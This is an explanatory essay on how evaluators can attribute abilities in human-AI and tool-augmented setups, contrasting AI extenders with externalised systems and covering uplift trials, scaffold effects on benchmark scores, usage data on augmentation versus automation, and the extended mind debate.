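# AI extenders and externalised AI systems: how to attribute abilities in human-AI and tool-augmented setups

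## Whose ability a combined score measures

People increasingly do intellectual work with AI, and AI systems use search engines, calculators and other programs. Attributing abilities in these setups means working out what each contributor can do from a result they produced together. This is mainly a problem for evaluators (the researchers, companies and public bodies that test AI systems). A test usually gives one score for the whole setup, but the decision based on that score often concerns only one contributor.

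For example, a translator might give a translation program the passages it will probably handle well, translate the ones it would probably get wrong, and correct any output that makes no sense. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, expect the result to be much better than either the translator or the program could produce alone. They offer this as an illustration and give no measurements. Suppose they are right, and someone asks an evaluator how good the program is.

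Suppose the text contains 100 difficult passages. The program alone gets 70 of them right, the translator alone 80, and the two together 90, which are exactly the passages that at least one of them can translate alone. The evaluator now has three questions to answer. The first is what the program can do alone, which is translate 70 passages. The second is what a person can do with it, and that depends on the person. This translator gets 90 right, while someone who accepts every sentence the program offers gets 70. The third is how much of the joint result is due to the program, which the scores only partly determine. Of the 90 passages, 10 required the program, 20 required the translator, and either could have translated the other 60 (70 + 80 − 90) alone. Crediting all 60 to the program is therefore the evaluator's choice and doesn't follow from the scores.

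The scores also don't show what happened that afternoon. The translator may have accepted the program's version of all 60 shared passages or typed out every one afresh, and the total would be 90 in both cases. Translation researchers solve part of this problem by grading the machine's draft and the corrected draft separately. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) did so for abstracts of scientific publications, using an error typology to profile each translation system and each group of human correctors. The work is slow (the human annotation covered around twenty texts out of several hundred), and it requires a draft that the program finished before anyone edited it, which doesn't exist when person and program take turns within a sentence.

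### Terms

An ability, or capability, is what a system can do under stated conditions, while performance is what it did on one occasion. A program that mistranslates a contract because the scan was unreadable has performed badly, but it may still be able to translate contracts from clean text. Because their conditions differ, "can translate contracts" and "can translate contracts when a lawyer corrects the terminology" are different abilities, and the same good translation could be evidence for either.

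A combined setup is everything that contributed to the tested result. A component is a part of the setup that an evaluator can remove, replace or test separately.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them | SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks |
| Language model | A large neural network that has learned from human-written text to produce text | Claude Opus 4.5 |
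| Tool | A resource that a person or model calls on during a task | A calculator |
| Scaffold | The program around a language model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries; many authors call it a harness | Claude Code, a program in which Claude models write software |
| Agent | A language model together with the scaffold that lets it act over many steps | Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code |
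| Baseline | The condition with which an evaluator compares a combined setup | The same person with a search engine but no AI |

### Three kinds of combined setup

The most familiar kind of combined score comes from a person using an AI. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial, is a typical example. The trial gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and each participant chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying home to calling an ambulance. Participants in the treatment groups consulted one of three language models as often as they liked, and a control group provided the baseline. The researchers compared each participant's choice with the answer of three physicians. The score therefore measured a person who had to describe the illness, read the reply and decide whether to believe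 it, and whatever medical knowledge the model had could affect the score only through those steps. How closely the AI is tied to the person's thinking varies. At one end, an AI extender works as part of how the user does the task, and its benefit disappears when it is removed. At the other end, an externalised system takes over the task and carries it out apart from the user.

A language model that works with tools inside a scaffold is a combined setup too, even though no person takes part during the run. The scaffold builds the model's input from the task description, the list of tools and the record of earlier steps. It classifies the model's output as a final answer, a tool request or a malformed string. It also passes on tool requests, handles errors, shortens the record when it gets too long, and ends the run. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and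 colleagues, 2026) points out that each of these steps reflects somebody's design decision, but the score is usually published under the model's name alone.

In the remaining setups, people steer or check an AI that does most of the work, as on Ford's assembly lines. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the carmaker uses smartphones as cameras to examine hose and electrical connections. When the vision system finds a fault, it alerts an operator, who corrects it before the part moves down the line. Veteran engineers also reprogram the company's AI tools to prevent glitches. The number of faulty cars that leave the plant therefore depends on the AI tools, the operators and the engineers.

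These kinds overlap. When a programmer supervises a coding agent, the programmer is a person using an AI, the agent is a model in a scaffold, and the programmer's corrections steer it. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because evaluators tend to overlook a different contribution in each. They forget the user's skill when testing a person with a chatbot, the scaffold when testing an agent, and the supervisors when testing a supervised system.

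### What goes wrong when the credit is misplaced

Language models might help untrained people do dangerous biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the years of training such work takes rule out this risk, at least for work done on a computer. Novices with access to several leading models beat novices without access on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The models alone frequently outscored the novices who used them, so testing only the models would overstate what novices achieve with their help.

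The opposite error can occur in a physical laboratory. A language model can't handle cells, so on its own it would score nothing at growing them. Yet *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a working laboratory, found that novices with access to language models succeeded at cell culture in less time and with fewer attempts. Access made no difference on the trial's main outcome, a sequence of three tasks that stands in for a longer genetic-engineering procedure, but this is weak evidence because so few participants in either group completed the sequence. Neither the models' benchmark scores nor their inability to do physical work would have predicted these mixed results. The researchers had to measure uplift, the gain that people make with the AI over a baseline without it.

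Employers face the same problem when they attribute the combined output of people and software to the software alone. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive acknowledged that it had gone too far in relying on an AI chatbot to cut costs. Bussewitz (2026) reports this and several similar reversals in *What to consider if a company … wants you back*, and adds that nobody knows how common they are.

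It is unclear whether Ford, which often appears in the same list, ever dismissed anyone in favour of AI. Rosenholtz reported in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* that the company had rehired 350 engineers because AI could not match their experience. Ford answered that it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent", while Rogelberg describes a mix of former employees and people from suppliers. Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering did concede that the company had mistakenly expected AI to produce a high-quality product once given the design requirements, and had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. Ford has since risen from tenth to first among mainstream brands in an industry survey of initial quality. It was using both the veterans' weekly design reviews and more than a thousand AI cameras, so we cannot tell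 from the ranking alone which of the two it could do without.

Readers of leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by benchmark score, can make a similar mistake. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of the tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of one another in the standard scaffold. A reader who saw the higher figure beside the model's name and compared it with rivals' scores from the standard scaffold would conclude that the model was far ahead, though most of the gap came from the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues observe that people use such scores to compare models, to track the field's progress, and to choose an agent to deploy. The score is well defined as it stands only for the last use, since whoever deploys the agent gets the model and the scaffold together.

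### Augmentation, automation and the missing inputs

The difficulty is older than language models. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, distinguished a close partnership of people and computers from two other arrangements. In the "mechanically extended man" of earlier technology, a human operator supplied initiative and direction, and the machine extended the operator's arm or eye. In automation, the machine took over, and the remaining people did what nobody had managed to automate. Licklider suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines", a name that fits many supervised AI systems today. In the partnership he hoped for, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

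Licklider warned that this division would often be hard to score. If the person and the computer both recall relevant precedents, and the computer then recommends what the person was already inclined to do, their contributions will be hard to separate. The 60 shared passages in the translation example pose the same problem. Counting hours would not help either. When Licklider recorded his own working time in 1957, about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Few people would say that a computer that took over all of those tasks had done most of the science, even though it would have done most of the labour.

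In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Engelbart held that a capability belongs to the whole system that performs the process, which consists of a person and the language, artifacts and methods in which that person has trained. He also divided such processes into steps. Writing a memo, for instance, consists of planning, developing the subject matter, composing, producing a copy and distributing it. For a short memo, the first three steps may take place entirely in the writer's mind, while the last two combine human processes with those of artifacts. For a complex memo, all five may combine them, if only because the writer plans with pencil and paper. But Engelbart added one further capability, calling up the right step at the right moment, and he thought organisation was the most likely source of the system's intelligence. If so, a list of what each part can do will not fully describe what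 the system can do. He also judged that no existing theory could evaluate the performance of such a system, and that progress would need experiments.

Mainstream AI research pursued a different goal. Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold quote, refers to machines that perform tasks which would require intelligence in a human. On that view any help from people is a shortfall, so it makes sense to discount a result for the help that went into it. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, proposed that a given level of performance demonstrates less AI progress the more human input it requires. He made the rule conditional on other things being equal, because extra human input can also raise what person and machine achieve together, and then it may accompany more progress.

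Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, turned the complaint into a system of accounts. Reports of AI progress, they argued, plot performance and neglect what went into it. They listed eight resources: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human manipulation, computation, network and calendar time. In the simplest version the value of a system to a user is

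U = B(ψ) − Σ C(r),

where B(ψ) is the benefit from performance ψ and the sum runs over the cost C of each resource r. Where users weigh the costs differently, one can at least discard any system that another equals or beats on every count.

They tried this on AlphaGo, DeepMind's series of programs that play the board game Go. They measured human input by the playing strength of the people whose games a program had learned from. AlphaGo Fan, an early version trained on human games, drops out of the comparison because AlphaGo Zero played better with less computation and no human games. By their count, none of the papers on the series described the hardware. Published reports on a collection of programs that play Atari video games covered data, computation and performance fairly regularly, but little else. Such accounting can also reveal burdens on outsiders. When a company replaces its call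 centre with an automated line, it saves wages, but its customers lose time and get frustrated.

However, a resource's cost does not show how much it contributes. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues themselves mention the hand-built features in the AlphaGo programs that encoded which moves were legal and which stones were open to capture. That knowledge was crucial, but reusing it in the next match cost nothing. An evaluator who looked only at running costs would overlook it until someone tried to move the program to another game. A full list of inputs is therefore the place to start an attribution, but it does not determine how to divide the credit among them.

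Even using the list requires knowing what counts as an input and what belongs to the system. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) discusses this because a system can fail when it loses something it depends on, as a navigation program does without its satellite signal. Under "social coupling", the paper notes that it is sometimes hard to determine where a system starts and ends. An AI may support a person's thinking so closely that it is unclear where human cognition stops, and people may carry out steps of a computation that everyone else thinks the machine performs.

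## AI extenders and externalised systems

Even where the boundary between a person and an AI is unclear, one can remove the AI and see what the person does without it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold built this test into their definition of a cognitive extender. An extender is an external element, physical or virtual, "coupled to enable, aid, enhance, or improve cognition", and when it is absent, the user loses all of its positive effect or more. They adapted the definition from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who wrote about physical objects made to aid cognition. Their version also includes software and natural objects, such as the sun when someone navigates by it. It excludes learned rules of thumb, as well as drugs that improve cognition, which work inside the head.

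Vold and Hernández-Orallo, in *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, count a tool as an AI extender only if its AI is directly responsible for the capability that user and tool display together. They also hold that an extender is literally part of its user's mind, a claim that rests on the extended mind thesis. An evaluator can distinguish extenders from externalised systems without accepting that claim.

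### The removal clause

Let a₀ be a person's score on a task before ever using the system, s the score with it, and a₁ the score after somebody takes it away. The benefit is s − a₀, and the loss on removal is s − a₁. The clause requires the loss to be at least as large as the benefit:

s − a₁ ≥ s − a₀, which simplifies to a₁ ≤ a₀.

The joint score s drops out, leaving only the condition that the person must be no better at the task afterwards than before.

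The translator in the earlier example gets 80 passages right alone and 90 with the program. If the score returns to 80 when the program is removed, the whole benefit is lost. If it falls to 74, the loss is 16 points against a benefit of 10, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold call atrophy. If it falls only to 86, the translator has kept 6 of the 10 points, so the program fails the clause.

That last result is awkward because a translator who picks up a few good idioms from the program would disqualify it as an extender, even if nothing else about the work had changed. Hernández-Orallo and Vold themselves expect users' skills to develop along with the technology. It seems more sensible to apply the clause only to the part of the benefit that disappears. On that reading, 4 points of the translator's improvement came from extension and the other 6 from learning.

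Applying the clause also requires a score from before the person started using the system, which evaluators often lack. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always follows a navigation app and would barely find the way without it. If she learned the job with the app, she has lost no ability, whereas the ability of a colleague who once knew every street and now gets equally lost has atrophied. Both drivers would get the same score if tested without the app today.

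### Five relations between a translator and a program

Hernández-Orallo and Vold call the extendee A and the extender E. The extendee is usually a person, but they also allow animals and AI systems, so a language model that uses a calculator could be A. They use translation to show how one function can take several forms. The scores below continue the invented example.

| Notation | Relation | In translation | Passages right |
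|---|---|---|---|
| A[E] | E extends A | The translator works through the text with the program, keeps the harder sentences and corrects the output | 90 |
| A + E | A and E collaborate | Each translates the whole text, and an editor picks the better version of every passage | 90 |
| A ← E | E replaces A | The program translates the whole text in one batch | 70 |
| AE | A has internalised E | The translator has studied the program's output, learned from it and now works alone | 86 |
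| A[∅] | Somebody has taken E away | The translator has come to depend on the program and has to work without it | 74 |

Extension and collaboration both produce a score of 90 here, so an evaluator can't tell from the score which took place. Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguish them by whose work it is. They treat A + E as a collective with its own capabilities, and A[E] as one individual who now works differently. They think ownership should follow the same distinction, so the translator would own what A[E] produces, while A and E would share what A + E produces.

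AE and A[∅] look alike for a different reason, since in both cases the evaluator tests a translator without a program. The evaluator can tell learning from atrophy only by comparing the score with the original 80, and gains and losses can cancel out. A translator who has learned to handle six more passages but can no longer handle six others will still score 80 and appear unchanged.

Whether to test people with their extender (A[E]) or without it (A[∅]) depends on what the examiner wants to know. Hernández-Orallo and Vold ask which form to use for college exams, job interviews and intelligence tests. They are more definite about safety. They see the danger in A[∅], when a person's extender suddenly fails, and want certifiers to look especially at what happens when an extender changes or stops working.

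### Electricity and the hired interpreter

The removal clause alone would count far too many things as extenders. If an office loses power, everyone there loses the whole benefit that electricity brought to their work. They may even do worse than clerks did before electrification, because the office no longer has typewriters. Similarly, a client who hires a translator to read a Finnish contract can't understand it once the translator leaves. The account needs its other two conditions, coupling and the extender's lack of autonomy, to exclude these cases.

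In 2019 Hernández-Orallo and Vold explained coupling mainly by contrast with batch work, in which the user hands over a task and later collects the result. In their later chapter, Vold and Hernández-Orallo adopt a list of eight dimensions from the philosopher Richard Heersmink. These are the flow of information between person and tool, the tool's reliability, the durability of the relationship, the person's trust in the tool, how smoothly the person handles it, how easily the person understands the information it gives, how well it fits the person, and how much it has transformed the person's thinking. Each is a matter of degree and describes a relation between one person and one tool, so the same program may be tightly coupled to one translator and loosely to another.

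Electricity is reliable, durable and trusted, but the current is the same whatever is in the Finnish contract, so it fails on information flow. It would not be an AI extender in any case. The hired human is harder to exclude, because an interpreter who has sat beside the same diplomat for ten years, translating every sentence, would do well on most of Heersmink's dimensions.

Autonomy has to be what rules out the interpreter as an extender, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold call an extender's lack of autonomy "crucial" to distinguishing extension from collaboration. Yet they also say that a parent can extend a child, and the later chapter discusses the well-known example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on his companion Inga to remember where the museum is. Parents and companions are as autonomous as interpreters, so the account is consistent only if autonomy concerns the role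 someone or something plays in a particular task. When Inga supplies an address Otto asked for, she isn't deciding where to go. An interpreter who only translates each sentence would then also be an extender, while one who starts negotiating on the diplomat's behalf would not.

### What an evaluator could observe

If coupling and autonomy describe a use, an evaluator has to look for them in records of that use. It is easy to establish who set the overall goal, but this tells us little, because even a publisher who sends off a novel for batch translation has set the goal. The smaller decisions are more informative. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a language model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each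 one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Claude therefore looks like an extender if we judge by planning, but like an externalised system if we judge by execution.

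One can also count how often control passes back and forth. A typical session in the same data had about four turns, and each prompt set off around ten actions by Claude. But a user who types "shorter" twenty times has contributed very little, while a single prompt can contain a great deal of thought. Prompts in sessions that the classifier rated as expert set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, against 5 actions and 600 words in novice sessions. Expert sessions also succeeded more often. The longest stretches of independent work thus tended to follow instructions from people who knew the subject well. (The classifier rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.)

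The best single sign of extension is probably that the user corrects the errors, because doing so requires understanding the work. The translator who sees where the program fails is still translating, but the client who reads no Finnish cannot catch a mistranslation and has handed the task over, however many messages they exchange with the program. Usage records rarely show directly who corrects the errors. In its account of a pilot programme for outside researchers, Anthropic (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford University found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. However, someone can adapt a text to their taste without noticing that it is wrong, and the researchers also found that people varied in how much of Claude's output they understood.

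Finally, an extender should change how its user works, which can only be seen by following the same person over time. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the company's employees as they adopted new AI tools, and found that the employees' output rose. Employees also began doing "meta-work", which included building tools to keep track of their agents and monitoring what the agents did. This is a large change in how people work, but it comes from delegating work to agents. A changed routine is therefore evidence of extension only if the person still does the task, but in a different way.

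An experiment could go further than records. Biempica (2026) proposes altering the model's memory, context or training to see whether the user's reasoning changes, and altering the user's goals or prompts to see whether the model's output changes. Finding that prompts affect output would be close to trivial, since even a batch translator's output changes with the text it is given. The effect on the user could be more informative. If swapping the model changes the finished document but not how the user plans, checks or asks, the user has probably handed the task over.

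### Autonomous extenders and harmful ones

In *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026) object to the 2019 account's assumptions that AI can extend cognition only insofar as it is not autonomous and that extension always enhances the user's capacities.

Some of the devices that Vold and Hernández-Orallo imagine support the objection about autonomy. Lewis, a ten-year-old with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, has a device that monitors his movements, speech and gaze, makes recommendations, and reports to his teachers and family. It does this without Lewis asking each time. The chapter still presents the device as an AI extender, but something that takes so much initiative seems autonomous in the ordinary sense.

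Hernández-Orallo and Vold could answer that the device is helping Lewis do what he is trying to do, and that only the boy and the device together are autonomous. Telakivi and colleagues likewise describe extenders as parts of a hybrid that is autonomous as a whole. This answer keeps the device as an example of an extender, but it makes lack of autonomy a condition on how the user and the AI are coupled, which nobody can check by examining the AI alone. Cassinadri and Bianchini would then be right that a system capable of acting alone can extend someone, and the remaining dispute would be whether to call it autonomous while it does so.

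The objection about enhancement is harder to answer. The translator who accepts every sentence the program offers scores 70 with it and 80 alone. They may use the program as constantly as a more careful colleague does, and they trust it more. But the program has no positive effect, so it is not an extender by the 2019 definition. Hernández-Orallo and Vold could reply that they discuss harm, including atrophy and mental laziness, but atrophy reduces A[∅], and here A[E] is already worse than the translator was alone.

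If a system must help its user to count as an extender, an evaluator can't classify it until after testing whether it helps. It is better to classify a use by how the system and user are coupled, and then measure the benefit, which may be negative.

Cassinadri and Bianchini also replace the single relation of extension with three, taken from Fasoli's taxonomy of cognitive artifacts:

- In a constitutive relation, the person could not carry out the process at all without the artifact. A client with no Finnish who works through a letter with the program, asking about each ambiguous word, is in this position.
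- In a complementary relation, the artifact and the person's own abilities share the work, as with the careful translator.
- In a substitutive relation, the artifact does what the person could have done, as when a translator sends the whole text to the program to save time.

These relations do not determine whether the result improves. Substituting a program that scores 70 lowers the result for a translator who would have scored 80 and raises it for one who would have scored 50. The relations do, however, indicate which comparison will be informative. The client's score without the program is close to zero, so nearly the whole joint result counts as benefit, although the program might not have produced it without the client's questions. When the translator is in a hurry, the joint score is the program's own score.

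### Essays and coding agents

Suppose a student writes an essay and goes through it line by line with a chat assistant, asking whether a paragraph follows from the last, what a critic would say, or whether a date is right. The student rejects some of the answers and uses others to rewrite the paragraph. Later, the student asks the same assistant for 2,000 words on another subject and submits them unread. The model is an extender in the first case and an externalised system in the second, although it has not changed. The label depends on how the model is used, not on whether its developer calls it an "assistant" or an "agent".

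Bianchini (2026), in *Where and How AI Shapes our Thinking is the Key Point*, mentions an intermediate case, in which people have a system such as GPT write a text entirely from their own ideas. If we separate the writing from the ideas, the user has handed over only the writing, unless the draft leads them to rethink their ideas. In that case, the user is thinking with the model again. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, consider this kind of coupling closer to social cognition than to classic extension. That would put it nearer to A + E than to A[E] in the notation above.

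The amount of human input can vary widely for the same kind of task. In the June 2026 report of its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations that produced a blog post or an article. The median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat product and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, while the median session in Claude Code contained one human prompt. Stronger models don't account for all of the difference, because a classifier also rated Claude's autonomy higher in Claude Code among sessions that used Claude Sonnet, one of the company's model classes. The gap was 0.26 points on a five-point scale, averaged over all kinds of output.

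A coding agent that works for three hours and then asks a question is harder to classify. It is an externalised system while it works, but whether the question changes that depends on its content. If the agent asks whether it may delete a folder and the programmer clicks "yes", the programmer has supervised the work but contributed almost nothing to its design. If the agent presents two ways to structure a database and the programmer uses knowledge of how the customers behave to pick one and explain why, the programmer has supplied part of the solution. A single session can contain both kinds of exchange, so an evaluator should classify each decision before labelling the whole session.

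An agent that stops to wait for a person is not necessarily closely coupled with them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. The agents evidently need people, but the people may not be following the work. At Anthropic, the agents' interactive working hours outnumbered the employees' by six to one in August 2026. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

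Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect some companies to present their products as extended humans where rules forbid autonomous systems or require a human in the loop. This would also shift responsibility from the manufacturer to the user. A programmer who approves every request without reading it would technically satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop.

### How use divides between augmentation and automation

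No large study has sorted AI use into extenders and externalised systems. The closest substitute is the Economic Index's division between augmentation, in which people collaborate with Claude, and automation, in which they delegate to it. The March 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026) describes five types of interaction and how Anthropic groups them. The right-hand column of the table, which is not from Anthropic, gives the nearest relation in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation.

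| Type | What the user does | Anthropic's group | Nearest relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, such as translating a document | Automation | A ← E |
| Feedback loop | Sends the result back with a further request, such as making an email more casual | Automation | A ← E, sometimes A[E] |
| Task iteration | Develops the work together with Claude | Augmentation | A[E] or A + E |
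| Validation | Asks Claude for feedback on the user's own work | Augmentation | A[E] or A + E |
| Learning | Asks Claude to explain something | Augmentation | AE |

In Anthropic's first figures, published in February 2025, augmentation accounted for 57 per cent of use and automation for 43 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). By the September 2025 report, automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai, the company's consumer product. Augmentation was ahead again in data from November 2025, in which Anthropic classified 52 per cent of conversations as augmented and 45 per cent as automated. The augmented share was slightly higher in February 2026.

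Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77 per cent of business uses of its API, which lets other software send requests to Claude, followed automated patterns. Automation on the API had decreased sharply by February 2026. However, Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks, so one record may cover only part of what a programmer delegated.

In the February 2026 data, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to iterate with Claude and much less likely to delegate to it through directive tasks. They may have learned to use Claude as an extender. But the comparison is between different people at one moment, so early adopters may have been different to begin with, or those who only wanted to delegate may have left.

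These percentages are only a rough guide to extension. "Augmentation" includes learning, which gives users an ability they keep without the AI, and "automation" includes exchanges in which the user corrects draft after draft. No one tested what these users could do without Claude. The result also depends on what the classifier is asked. The Stanford researchers asked who set the direction in Claude conversations from April and May 2026, and found that the person did in nearly three-quarters of them. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations.

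A user can hand over an entire task and still leave the AI very little to decide, so reasonable measures of automation and autonomy can differ widely. Anthropic gives a request to translate a document as an example of a directive interaction, which it counts as automated. But when its June 2026 report rated how much Claude decides for itself on a five-point scale, translations were among the outputs with the lowest autonomy, because the source text largely determines the answer.

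## Whether a tool can be part of the mind that uses it

If an extender is literally part of its user's mind, as Vold and Hernández-Orallo hold, the translator who gets 90 passages right with the program has the ability to translate 90. If the program is only a tool, the translator has the ability to translate 80 and gets help from the program with the other 10. Philosophers have argued about this since 1998, mostly with examples much simpler than a language model.

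### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can check whether a shape fits by imagining it rotated, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or by pressing a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems to be part of the player's thinking, and the button does the same job from outside the skull. They concluded that a process outside the head is part of thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

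Their second example concerns beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who in this original version is not Otto's companion but a stranger with an ordinary memory, recalls the address and walks there too. The argument runs as follows:

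1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her.
2. What makes stored information a belief is the role it plays in guiding action.
3. The notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory plays for Inga.
4. Being inside or outside the skull is not in itself a relevant difference.
5. Otto therefore also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and part of that belief was in the notebook.

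Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. The twin walks to the wrong street, and they think the best explanation is that he has a different belief from Otto.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Clark and Chalmers support it with three features of how Otto uses the notebook: it is always there and he rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily get information from it, and he automatically trusts what he reads. They mention a fourth, that Otto consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, but are unsure whether belief requires this.

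*From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* distinguishes two readings of their conclusion. On the narrow reading, the notebook is part of Otto's own mind. On the broader one, Otto and the notebook together make up a hybrid system. Only the narrow reading clearly justifies crediting Otto, rather than the pair, with remembering the address.

### The embedded view

Rupert (2004) defends a rival account, the embedded view, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*. On this view, thinking depends very heavily on things outside the body, often in unexpected ways, but those things are not part of it. Rupert's example is a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other living thing in the room. The man could keep a detailed mental picture of the room and search it for a match with his memory of the friend, or he could just glance around for signs of life. Glancing around saves him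 a lot of mental work, but on the embedded view this does not make the room part of his mind.

An embedded theorist would say that Otto believes the address is in his notebook, reads it, and only then believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers object that this takes "one step too many". Otto uses the notebook constantly, so every explanation of what he does would need an extra clause about it, even though nobody explains Inga's actions by her beliefs about her memory.

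Rupert appeals to a different kind of economy. He argues that if the embedded view explains the same findings, scientists should keep it, because it requires them to change less of what they already accept. It isn't obvious which kind of economy should matter more. Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023), in *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, note that the extended view offers simpler explanations but requires a stronger claim about what minds are made of.

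### Coupling and constitution

The best-known objection comes from the philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who accuse defenders of the extended mind of a "coupling-constitution fallacy". They argue that close interaction between a tool and a thinker does not show that the tool is part of the thinking. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms and so controls the heating, but the bending takes place in the strip, not in the room. Rupert makes a similar point about explanation. Fully understanding Germany's invasion of Poland requires knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

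This objection is not decisive, because the Otto argument does not move straight from "closely connected" to "part of". Step 3 requires the notebook to do what memory does, and the close connection is only evidence that it does. Critics therefore have to show that the notebook and memory play different roles. Adams and Aizawa proposed that thoughts have a meaning of their own, whereas marks on paper mean only what people have agreed they mean. Clark answered that people also think by picturing conventional symbols, such as Venn diagrams.

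Another difference, noted in Heersmink (2014), *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, is that memories in the brain blend with one another and change as new information arrives, while notebook entries stay as they are. Some defenders of the extended view accept this and no longer require outside resources to work like the brain. According to the philosopher John Sutton, whom Heersmink follows, an outside resource can belong to a thinking system because it does well what brains do badly.

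This version suits language models better, since they can do things a brain cannot, such as draft 2,000 words in a few seconds. But it drops the step that was supposed to show that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Heersmink accepts that complementing the brain cannot be sufficient for being part of a mind, because too many things would qualify.

### How far a mind could spread

That concession leads to the second main objection. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the telephone directory, the library and the internet might be part of everyone's. Carter and Kallestrup, in *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, describe a version that worries epistemologists, in which people would gain an "explosion of knowledge" by having the right devices nearby. Rupert sees a problem for science too. If a person formed a system with everything that helps to explain their thinking, researchers would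 have to study either a vast number of short-lived systems or a single one containing the whole world.

Clark and Chalmers rely on their three conditions to prevent this. Someone who looks up one address in a guidebook does not consult it constantly, so the guidebook is not part of their mind. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail on several counts, except for a person who was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many smartphone users now fit that description. Clark and Chalmers also allowed that other people could be part of someone's mind, and suggested that a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about their favourite meals. An evaluator who accepts the waiter will find it hard to exclude the diplomat's interpreter without Hernández-Orallo and Vold's further requirement about autonomy.

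Online AI also meets the availability condition less reliably than a notebook does. New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who extend their thinking into such services become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. An occasional interruption would not disqualify a service, just as Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. But Clark and Chalmers do see a problem if the information is often missing when the person needs it.

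### Two attempts at a usable test

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed mutual manipulability in 2007 as a way to decide what belongs to a mechanism, and David Kaplan later applied it to the boundaries of cognition. A candidate part belongs to a process if changing either one changes the other. This excludes background conditions such as an office's power supply. Cutting the power stops a translator's work, but giving the translator a harder text barely affects the power supply.

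To apply the test to a language model, an experimenter would first interfere with it, perhaps by swapping it for a weaker one or inserting errors into its output, and see whether the translation changes. They would then change the whole task, for instance by asking for a legal style, and see whether the model works differently. Almost any model would pass, and so would a batch service whose client never reads the result, because replacing its program would change the translation, and giving it a different contract would change what the program does.

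The experimenter must decide what the process is before testing what belongs to it. If the process is producing an English version of the contract, the program is clearly a component. If it is the client's decision whether to sign, the program belongs only if its output affects the client's reasoning and that reasoning affects what the program does next, for example through follow-up questions. The second condition is hard to test cleanly because a harder text goes directly into the program as well as to the client, so a change in the program's output does not show that the client's thinking caused it.

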